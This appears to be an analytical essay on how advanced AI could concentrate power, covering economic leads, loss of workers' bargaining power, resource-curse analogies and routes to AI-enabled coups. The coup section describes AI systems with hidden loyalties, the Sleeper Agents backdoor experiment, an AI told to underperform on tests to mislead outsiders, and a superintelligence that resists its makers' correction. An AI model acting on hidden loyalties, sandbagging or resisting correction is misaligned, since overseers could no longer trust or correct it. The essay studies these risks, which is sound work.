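The leading AI companies have stayed close so far. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index with a score of 169, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Google was two to three months behind. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Within about a week, Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

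Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long they took to match the scores of the best proprietary models. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The lag is longer for hacking, at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The lag may also be growing. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If capability doubled every month, a nine-month lag would be a 512-fold gap in capability.

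A model that is months behind the leader can still take business from it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Models that trail the leader can also do serious damage. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

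More efficient training helps followers match old models more than it helps them overtake the leader. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. A company with a third of the leader's computing power could therefore match today's best model in a year, but the leader can use the same efficiency gains to train a better one.

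Computing power also limits how fast anyone can pull ahead. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which is fast but far slower than doubling every month. About 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This gives American developers a large advantage over Chinese ones, but no single American developer has most of the computing power.

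These comparisons cover only released models, so they would not show whether one developer had an internal model a year ahead of everyone else's.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A large lead in AI still has to become wealth or force. One peaceful route is to "outgrow the world", which means becoming richer than everyone else combined. If an actor's share of world output is s, its economy grows at rate g and everyone else's grows at rate h, then its share after t years is:

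s(1+g)^t ÷ [s(1+g)^t + (1−s)(1+h)^t]

The United States produces about 25% of world output. If its economy grew 30% a year while the rest of the world grew 3%, it would produce more than half of world output in about 5 years and 99% in about 24. No large country has sustained growth near 30% a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses that rate as the threshold for "explosive" growth of the whole world economy.

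The result depends heavily on what happens elsewhere:

| Starting share | Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to pass half | Years to pass 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 3% | 5 | 24 |
| 25% | 30% | 20% | 14 | 71 |
| 25% | 30% | 25% | 28 | 145 |
| 0.6% (about Walmart's share) | 30% | 3% | 22 | 42 |

If other countries can buy or copy enough of the technology to grow at 25% a year, the leader needs almost thirty years to reach half of world output. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country would therefore need a lasting monopoly on the best AI, or at least on what makes it economically useful. Open-weight models currently catch up with the best models within months.

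Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a scenario in which growth keeps accelerating. Today a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers, but with AI and robots it could. The new workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones, and an initial lead would widen on its own. The essay acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

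Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. If the United States stopped trading with other countries while it produced 25% of world output, the countries producing the other 75% could outgrow it, so it would first need to produce more than half. Forethought considers that plausible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar gain would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

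According to the essay, the hardest objection to answer is that technology spreads. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, as DeepSeek did when it built its R1 model with training techniques that American companies had developed. The leader also needs other countries' factories and workers to get the most from its AI. An American superintelligence might show German workers how to build advanced robots in existing German factories, but those robots, and the ones they built next, would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own country richer. Forethought thinks the government might do so if it wanted to keep authoritarian countries behind, if it extended its existing controls on chip exports, or if a small group had seized power.

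To turn a small lead into a lasting one on its own, a company would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has roughly $400 trillion of it. A Forethought essay considers a company that acquires $1 trillion of machines and has nine months before rivals catch up. If the machines doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion of them by then. But the essay estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AI can do all human work, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion. A later note puts the chances higher, because AI could be much more capable by the time the race in physical capital begins. Forethought still considers the outcome unlikely, though "strikingly plausible".

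Recent revenue growth doesn't settle whether a small lead in AI could become a lasting lead in power. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026, and Anthropic's has been growing tenfold a year. Three more years at that rate would take Anthropic's revenue from $65 billion to $65 trillion, about half of current world output. The company would run short of customers, chips or electricity long before then.

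The country and the company also need everyone else to let them continue. Governments can tax, break up or nationalise a company, and its rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. States that expect to lose their independence may threaten war. The American economy is hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington cannot dictate to a government with nuclear weapons. Enough technological progress might let the leader find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them, but economic growth alone would not.

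If a country got far ahead, it might make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Far more energy is available there than on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy. But a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only about 60% of the resources in space, and nobody knows whether being first would let it claim more.

### Do human institutions set the pace?

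Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. For example, AI may find a promising drug in an afternoon, but clinical trials still take years. They would try to make the trials faster rather than assume that superintelligence will remove the obstacle. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, followers would have time to catch up while the leader waited for customers, regulators and builders.

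They also doubt the first step. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. This result does not conflict with METR's main finding, which concerns well-specified tasks. Much AI research consists of such tasks, like making code run faster or raising a test score, and AI can speed these up while people still choose the questions. Full automation would require AI to do the open-ended work as well.

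The best reply to their argument about institutions is that a developer can do AI research in its own data centres, without clinical trials or waiting for other companies to reorganise. Slow institutions may even help the leader, because they include courts, legislatures and regulators. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares rapid technological change to a world where people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It also notes that a key US meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice. If technology moved ten times as fast, that month would matter as much as ten months do now.

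The reply is convincing for software, where a company could gain a large advantage in hacking or persuasion before most institutions had reacted. It is less convincing for factories and weapons, which require land, raw materials, electricity and physical testing, and which other people can see and obstruct. Kapoor and colleagues' objection is therefore much stronger against outgrowing the world than against a sudden lead in capability.

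### Would selling every internal model help?

Cotra considers trying to keep several AI companies level, but notes that a close race leaves less time for safety work and that a tie would be hard to engineer. She is more interested in legally requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company.

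The sales rule would directly target the leader's exclusive access. Government agencies, rival companies and independent researchers could defend themselves with the same AI as the leader, and they would know what it could do. But sales would have to begin almost at once. If capability were doubling monthly, a three-month delay would let the leader keep its eightfold advantage.

Buyers would also need enough computing power to use the model properly. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies use about 10,000 times more computing power on their models than ordinary customers do. A company could obey the rule and still set a prohibitive price or keep most of its chips for itself. The rule would therefore have to cover price and capacity too, which would make it much more like electricity grid regulation than an ordinary duty to sell.

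The most serious objection to Cotra's rule is that a company would have to either release an internal model that its own staff considered unsafe or stop using it, even for research on how to make it safe. Hadshar suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors. That seems the better rule for dangerous models, although someone would have to decide who is trustworthy.

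Cotra adds the second requirement because selling a model would not help much if it secretly favoured its maker. She says a third party would need to check compliance with both requirements. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that a developer can give outsiders detailed access, but Anthropic agreed to that visit and decided which evidence the public could read. An inspector enforcing Cotra's requirements would need a legal right of entry. The inspector would also need a definition of what counts as a model in use, because a developer could use partly trained versions for research long before it had a finished product to sell.

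## Do rulers still need the public when AI does the work?

A government or company could gain power over the public without pulling far ahead of its rivals. It would only have to stop needing people. The argument that AI could make this possible has four steps:

1. Rulers depend on the public's work, taxes and obedience.
2. People can win concessions, including political rights, by threatening to withhold these things.
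3. If AI does nearly all the work, rulers no longer depend on the public.
4. Political rights then lose their main support, and rulers can ignore or abolish them.

Hardly anyone disputes that rulers depend on the public today. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. People disagree about how much of democracy this dependence explains, how much work AI would have to take over to end it, and whether rights can survive once the public can no longer back them with a threat.

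### Democracy as a bargain

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson set out the best-known theory of political rights as a concession in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their model, a rich elite governs a poorer majority that is usually too disorganised to threaten it. Occasionally a war or a recession makes revolt possible, and the elite must repress the majority, give it money or share power. Money alone may not be enough, because the elite can stop paying once the threat has passed. The right to vote is harder to take back, so extending it makes the elite's promise to keep sharing its wealth believable. One of their main examples is Britain, where the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that he wanted reform to prevent a revolution. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) similarly explains the welfare state as industrial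 countries' way of heading off socialist revolutions.

A small example shows how AI could change the bargain. Suppose workers demand a political right, and will perhaps strike if the ruler refuses. The ruler concedes if:

chance of a strike × loss from a strike > cost of conceding

Suppose a ruler who refuses workers' demands faces a 50% chance of a strike, and conceding would mean a loss of 20. If a strike would do 60 in damage, the expected loss from refusing is 30, so the ruler concedes. If AI can do most of the strikers' jobs, so that a strike would do only 5 in damage, the expected loss is 2.5 and the ruler refuses. The decision changes when the damage from a strike falls below 40. Here, AI would have to reduce that damage by just over a third, which is far short of replacing everyone.

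AI could change the other numbers too. Surveillance might make strikes harder to organise, and if the chance of a strike fell below one in three, even a loss of 60 would not persuade the ruler to make concessions. But AI could also make concessions cheaper. In a much richer economy, a comfortable income for everyone might cost the ruler only 2, which is less than the expected loss of 2.5. Rulers would have less reason to concede votes than money, because the richer the state becomes, the more they stand to lose in an election.

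People in a democracy already have the vote, so a ruler would have to take it away. If the ruler would lose 20 by keeping free elections but expects to lose only 2.5 from strikes by ending them, then courts, rival politicians or disobedient officials must threaten more than 17.5 in further losses to deter the ruler from ending them. Democracy could therefore survive AI taking over the work, but it would depend much more on the law and on whoever enforces it.

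The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, in *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), examined transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict between elites and the poor in just over half of them. Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that democracy often comes from newly rich groups who want to stop the state from seizing their property. If they are right, some of the support for democracy would survive automation. The owners of rival AI companies might want independent courts and an elected parliament to protect them from the government and from each other. But they might not want everyone else to have a vote. For much of the nineteenth century, Britain's property owners protected themselves with a parliament that few people could elect.

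### Losing influence without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of the argument that does not require a ruler who wants to take anyone's rights away. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because these systems cannot run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has needed people.

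Consumers matter in the economy because they have money, which most of them earn by working. Companies that insist on human oversight may lose business to companies that let AI make decisions faster. Workers and employers may stop investing in skills that AI could soon make worthless, which would speed up the replacement of workers. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not be good evidence that workers were safe.

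People might still become rich, through investments or government payments, while AI systems made most economic decisions. In the worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities, even as the economy grew.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss things could keep a harmful ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, which they compare to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped these peoples make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, but their cultures have little influence on the countries they live in. The early evidence for a machine-driven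 culture is thin. The main example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney became part of the training data for later models, and users could easily get other companies' models to imitate it. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading.

A state could stop depending on people for its tax revenue, security forces and legal system. Politicians might still vote on laws, but AI would advise them on what to pass, write the text and interpret existing law for them.

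These changes could reinforce one another. A company that saves money by replacing workers can spend some of it on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, to win looser rules and higher profits. Some remedies could also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would prevent poverty, but the public would then depend on the government for money instead of the government depending on the public. Carvalho doubts that elites would have any incentive to support such payments.

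*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. But mass unemployment would reduce companies' sales and probably cause strikes and new laws, and any of these could slow investment in AI while people still had some leverage. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and countries that hold back on AI to lose out to those that don't, so their scenario depends heavily on competition.

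It also leaves open whether a few people would gain the power the public lost or whether people at the top would lose theirs too.

Carvalho describes a more extreme scenario in which an elite gains control. He presents it as a "tail risk", unlikely but bad enough to examine. Governments desperate for growth exempt AI companies from ordinary regulation, and those companies absorb much of the world economy, including energy and logistics. The companies can then punish a country by cutting off its access to AI. The elite, who no longer need workers or soldiers, undo reforms such as public education and withdraw from the rest of society. Meanwhile, people who cannot compete with AI stop learning difficult skills, so AI overtakes them sooner than if their abilities had stayed the same, and output could fall instead of growing rapidly.

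His closest historical comparison is with the indigenous societies that colonialism devastated. In this scenario, the economy becomes concentrated only if rivals struggle to catch up with the leading AI companies, which is doubtful while they are only months behind. The elite could lose interest in the public, and skills could collapse, even if rivals caught up easily.

### Is AI income like oil income?

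*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares income from AI to income from oil. Countries with valuable natural resources often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. One explanation is that a government with oil revenue has little reason to invest in its people. Schools and roads normally pay for themselves by making workers more productive and raising tax revenue, but oil brings in money whether or not people are educated. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to have the same incentive to neglect people. They think the effect would be stronger with AI, because it does not run out and could also replace the people an oil state still needs in its army and ministries.

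Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for differences such as income. He found some evidence for three explanations: governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on their security forces, and their people are less likely to move into the skilled jobs that help citizens organise.

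Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil-rich and oil-poor countries differ in too many other ways. They followed individual countries over time, with some data going back to 1800, and found that greater dependence on oil and minerals did not make countries less democratic in the long run. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's harm to democracy began only around 1980. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began receiving the money themselves.

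If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who receives the income from AI. The leading American developers are private companies, so the US government would get its share mainly through taxes. It would depend less on the public and more on a handful of companies, which could use that dependence to demand favours. A government that nationalised its AI industry would be much more like a modern oil state.

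Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5% of government revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If corporate taxes' share rose towards those levels, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

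Norway is the best-known country to have avoided the resource curse. When it found oil in 1969, it already had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and an active press. It saved much of the revenue in a public fund that Drago and Laine value at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. They also cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. That is encouraging for existing democracies, but Norwegians kept working and paying income tax, so their government still needed them. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, but it would be harder for one to survive when nobody needs its citizens' work.

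Dictatorships with similar resources can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the generosity of rulers like Oman's to the threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos took power during a rebellion in 1970, which gave him good reason to win people over. As in the strike example, the public got more where it could do the ruler more damage. Drago and Laine fear that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would make such revolts hopeless.

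### What labour's falling share of income can show

Some people think American income statistics already show workers losing out. Pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) uses a different measure, which begins in 1947, covers nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate for the work of the self-employed.

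The fall is large, but most of it is probably not due to AI. By the bureau's measure, labour's share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 53.7% in early 2026 (*A new low for American workers*, 2026). It dropped sharply in the 2000s, long before AI could do office work, and again after the COVID pandemic. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Audoly, Guerin and colleagues, 2026) compared the latest decline with earlier ones and found that the share moved with the business cycle much as it had before, and that reallocation within the economy contributed about as much. The paper was published in June, so it does not cover the most recent falls.

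Part of the decline in labor's share of income comes from how people report their earnings. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* describes research by the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who attribute about a third of the decline to tax law changes that led business owners to take their earnings as profit rather than wages. Many of these owners work in medicine, finance or professional services and do much the same job as before.

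In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, Long (2026) warns against assuming that whatever workers lose goes to shareholders. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries rose by 68%, while taxes on production and imports rose by 87% and rental income, which includes the value homeowners get from living in their own homes, rose by 92%. Dividends and interest payments rose by only 52%. But after-tax corporate profits rose by 113%, mainly because companies kept more of their earnings to reinvest. Long thinks this is good for the country, and it probably is good for growth, but those earnings still belong to the shareholders, and the people who run the companies decide how to spend them.

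Even a perfect measure of labour's share would be a poor measure of bargaining power. A ruler deciding whether to make concessions cares how much damage a strike would do, which may have little to do with how much the strikers earn. Electricity workers receive a tiny fraction of national income, but they could halt most of the economy. Labour's share could also stay high because of well-paid jobs that a government could easily do without. Kulveit and colleagues would also track AI's share of output, how much money AI systems spend without supervision and how many major corporate decisions they make. Those figures would be better evidence of who runs the economy, but they would still not show what would happen if everyone stopped working.

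### Could votes, shares or AI tools replace bargaining power?

Retired people cannot go on strike, yet pensions are among the largest items in many rich countries' budgets, partly because older people vote in large numbers. This is good evidence that a group can protect its interests without working. But pensioners' votes count because working judges and officials act on the result of an election. If AI systems loyal to a ruler held those posts, the ruler could ignore the result more easily.

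People in democracies still have both votes and jobs, so they could use that leverage now to strengthen legal protections, but they may not see the need in time. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28% expected it to affect their own job.

Another possibility is to give everyone a share in the companies or machines that do the work. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and the payments are very popular. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Shares that people own personally would be harder to take away than a payment that politicians set each year, though owners would still need courts to enforce their rights. Shares can also provide income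 without control, as Anthropic's new shareholders have found. Carvalho puts more weight on competition policy, which would stop a few companies from owning most of the economy to begin with.

AI might also make it easier for citizens to check on their rulers. In 2016, for example, Brazilian activists launched Rosie, software to find suspicious expense claims by members of parliament (Page, 2026, *AI and democracy*). Page also cites an experiment with around 3,000 participants, in which people who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true information from false. Ordinary internet searches helped about as much, so the experiment does not show that AI gives citizens a new advantage. Page adds that AI will help citizens only if it serves their interests and the companies behind it have limited influence over what it tells them.

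He is just as concerned that AI will help rulers monitor citizens. Towards the end of communist rule in East Germany, the secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants, together one for every 60 inhabitants. AI could watch everyone at a fraction of the cost. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Governments can also act faster than citizens on what they learn, since they can arrest a protest's organisers the day they identify them, while citizens who catch a politician lying still need an election or a court.

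### How much work would AI have to take over?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three possible meanings of disempowerment. People are dominated if someone has illegitimate power over them, incapacitated if they cannot build a good life, and disenfranchised if humanity has lost all influence over the course of civilisation. He is writing about AI systems that seize power for themselves, and concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, which he considers speculative.

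A human ruler with obedient AI could dominate the public without incapacitating people or disenfranchising humanity, since people might live comfortably and a human would still be in charge. But the ruler would need AI that could do most essential work, including physical work. If AI could do every office job but could not repair a power line or unload a ship, manual workers could still bring a country to a standstill. Robots would have to become much more capable and numerous before a ruler could do without these workers.

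Most people could lose their bargaining power well before then. As AI takes over more jobs, fewer and fewer workers can cause serious damage by striking. If a country's economy ran on data centres that only five hundred technicians could maintain, a strike by them would be a disaster for the ruler. But the ruler would find it much easier to make five hundred people rich than to keep sharing power with fifty million.

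## How could a company leader or a head of government take control?

A ruler who could do without most workers would still need some people, especially soldiers, officials and engineers. The need for their cooperation is the main obstacle to a power grab, which means illegitimately seizing control of a government or company. The most familiar power grab is a coup, in which soldiers or other insiders take over a state by force or the threat of it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies have had very few, because their soldiers are mostly loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

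In December 2024 the president of South Korea, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided violence. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he had not obeyed. The lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. He was the lawful commander of the army, but he could not succeed without its cooperation.

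Forethought fears that a company leader or head of government could use advanced AI to take control. This AI does not exist yet. It would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion, public administration and hacking, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers.

### Obedient staff, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The most obvious way for a leader to take control is to replace people with AI systems that obey only him. Human staff can resign, talk to journalists or quietly ignore an order. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals did not save the prosecutor, but they alarmed the public and Congress, and Nixon resigned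 ten months later. An obedient AI official would have carried out the order at once, with no resignation in protest to raise the alarm. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those constraints.

People can install such systems without planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military rushes to buy combat robots because war seems close. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders. The designers train them to obey both him and the law but never settle which comes first, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders, including some that could help him seize power. Forethought does not expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, since lawmakers and the press would push for robots that obey the law. But leaders want obedient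 staff for ordinary reasons too, and they are usually in a good position to get them.

A hidden loyalty is harder to resist because nobody knows about it. An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its ministry or army while working for someone else. Human plotters have to recruit accomplices, any of whom might inform on them, and an army can refuse to promote an officer whose loyalty it doubts. AI could remove both checks. If a chief executive had already replaced his engineers with obedient AI, he could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could then make their successors loyal to him too, and some of those successors could eventually run weapons.

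Crypto AG, a Swiss company that supplied encryption machines to more than 120 countries over the years, is a partial precedent. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it from 1970. They rigged many of the machines so they could read customers' messages, and most customers never found out.

Researchers have also built simple versions of the AI equivalent. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and code with deliberate weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which shows that a hidden trigger can survive such training. But following a trigger is far easier than pursuing a secret plan for years under inspection. Forethought acknowledges that in 2025 this kind of deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that inserting a hidden loyalty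 into a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult.

A plotter also usually faces opponents about as capable as he is, with their own strategists, lawyers and computer experts. Exclusive access to the best AI removes this check. If everyone had the same AI, they could continue to hold one another back. But a leading developer could pull ahead of the rest during an intelligence explosion, and a few people at the company could then deny their colleagues access to its best models. Today hundreds of employees need those models to do their research. Once AI does the research, a chief executive could keep the models to himself, perhaps in a version without safeguards, and claim this was for security. He could also order the AI to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimated it.

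These dangers reinforce one another, as Forethought illustrates with a fictional government project. Its leader, Dr Nathan Reeves, replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him. He then worries that the Pentagon will misuse superintelligence, so he makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president moves towards war, robots that the army thought it controlled surround the White House. Each step leaves fewer people who could tell Reeves to stop, though he sees each one as a precaution and doesn't start out wanting to rule anyone.

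A plotter would not need to automate a whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way, often because officers believed the coup had already won. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could mislead all of them at once.

An elected leader might not need force. He could remove the checks on his power one at a time, often by legal means, a process political scientists call backsliding. Governments have many powers that they seldom use because they lack staff. With cheap AI, a leader could investigate his opponents' every tax return, permit and campaign donation while ignoring those of his friends. He could also replace the people who run elections with AI that he controls.

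### How likely is each route?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), written under the pseudonym nonplus and also published in Forethought's newsletter, gives the most detailed estimates. Its overall estimate is a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and alignment succeeds.

The estimate depends on both assumptions, so a reader who sees only a 50% chance that both hold should put this danger at 11.5%. The chance of an AI takeover would come on top of that, because the estimate excludes alignment failures.

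Heads of government play a part in more than half of nonplus's 23%. In the two most likely routes, either an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI or the elected leader of a democracy allies with a top AI company. Routes through a company leader add up to only about 8%, apparently excluding those in which the leader is allied with a head of government.

These numbers are the judgement of one person, nonplus, who combines gut estimates with a simple model. The model's inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Such a model can keep estimates consistent with each other, but it can't provide evidence about events that have never happened. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the percentages because other people can check the reasons for it.

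The 23% is also not the chance of an AI-enabled coup. Someone could use AI to seize a medium-sized country without coming close to controlling the world. And an autocrat whose country overtook the democracies would not need a coup, because he would already rule it. Safeguards inside American companies and the American army would help against him only where they also kept the best models from being stolen.

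### Why a company has to get past its government

nonplus rates the company routes lower mainly because a company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Data centres are enormous, stay in one place and depend on the electricity grid. A company's leader and staff live within reach of the police, and its money is in banks that must obey court orders. A company leader who wanted to rule would have to disarm the state, deceive it or grow too fast for it to respond.

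In Forethought's version of the last possibility, a company automates its own research and then physical work, replaces all its employees and builds a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make small drones and uses the drones against the country's leaders. The story is coherent, but it depends on the government waiting a long time to act. A company with trillions of dollars in investment and factories full of general-purpose robots would attract attention well before it had an army. Governments might still hesitate because they would want the tax revenue and fear losing the lead to China.

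Deceiving the government seems more plausible than fighting it, since officials have no general right to inspect a model that an American company uses only internally. If the company also supplied models to the armed forces, they could unknowingly adopt one that was secretly loyal to the company's leader. That loyalty would have to go undetected in every inspection until the leader used it.

A chief executive who wanted to take control would have to get past the company's board. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that corporate governance wasn't designed to control political power and hasn't been tested for that purpose. By default, either the chief executive or the company's formal decision-making process would control an AI system built by a private company, and a chief executive might outwit the board or persuade it to join the plan. Forethought therefore tentatively prefers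 that a government lead the first project to build artificial general intelligence.

That preference is hard to reconcile with the estimate that most of the danger involves heads of government. If the state runs the project, it can no longer be the strongest outside check on the project's leaders. *AI-Enabled Coups* advises against a single national project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Such a project would probably have better security and less reason to rush, but nobody else would understand its models well enough to find a hidden loyalty in them, and the army would have only one supplier of AI. A government-led project would be safer than a private one if legislators from several parties, courts and perhaps allied countries could inspect it. Without such inspection, the head of government would have both the best AI and command of the army, the combination a company leader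 would find hardest to get.

An alliance between a company leader and a head of government would be dangerous because each has something the other needs. The head of government has soldiers, legal authority and the power to keep secrets, but may not have the best AI or anyone who can change whom it obeys. The company leader has both but fears the government. If they worked together, the officials who should stop the company would report to someone who benefits from its rise. The government could also use secrecy laws to silence employees and could hold back rival companies.

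A head of government would need only one AI company to cooperate. After Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms in early 2026, OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the department. That agreement was an ordinary contract, not part of a power grab, but it showed that one company's refusal can achieve little while the government has alternatives.

A company leader and a head of government who tried to take control together would have good reason to distrust each other. The company could secretly make the AI systems it supplied loyal to its own leader, and the head of government could have that leader arrested as soon as he was no longer useful. These fears might prevent some alliances, but they would also give each partner a reason to betray the other first, and whoever won would have sole control.

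### Would superintelligence end democracy by default?

Dickens makes a much stronger claim than Forethought. He thinks superintelligence will "by strong default" end liberal democracy, even if alignment succeeds and a democracy builds it first. He argues that liberal democracy relies on a balance of power in which no single person can do too much damage, and that whoever controls a superintelligence can defeat any opposition.

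He imagines that DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and that the head of the project decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the superintelligence defeats the army. If Congress orders DARPA to hand over control, DARPA refuses. Democracy could continue only if the head of the project allowed it.

Dickens sees two ways to avoid this and doubts both. One is slow progress, with AI widely shared at every stage and no new generation strong enough to overpower all the copies of the one before. But the best models need expensive hardware, developers have strong reasons not to share them, and sharing makes misuse easier. The other is a superintelligence that protects democracy and refuses orders to end it. It would have to resist its makers' attempts to correct it on this one matter, so any mistake in how they defined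 democracy would be permanent.

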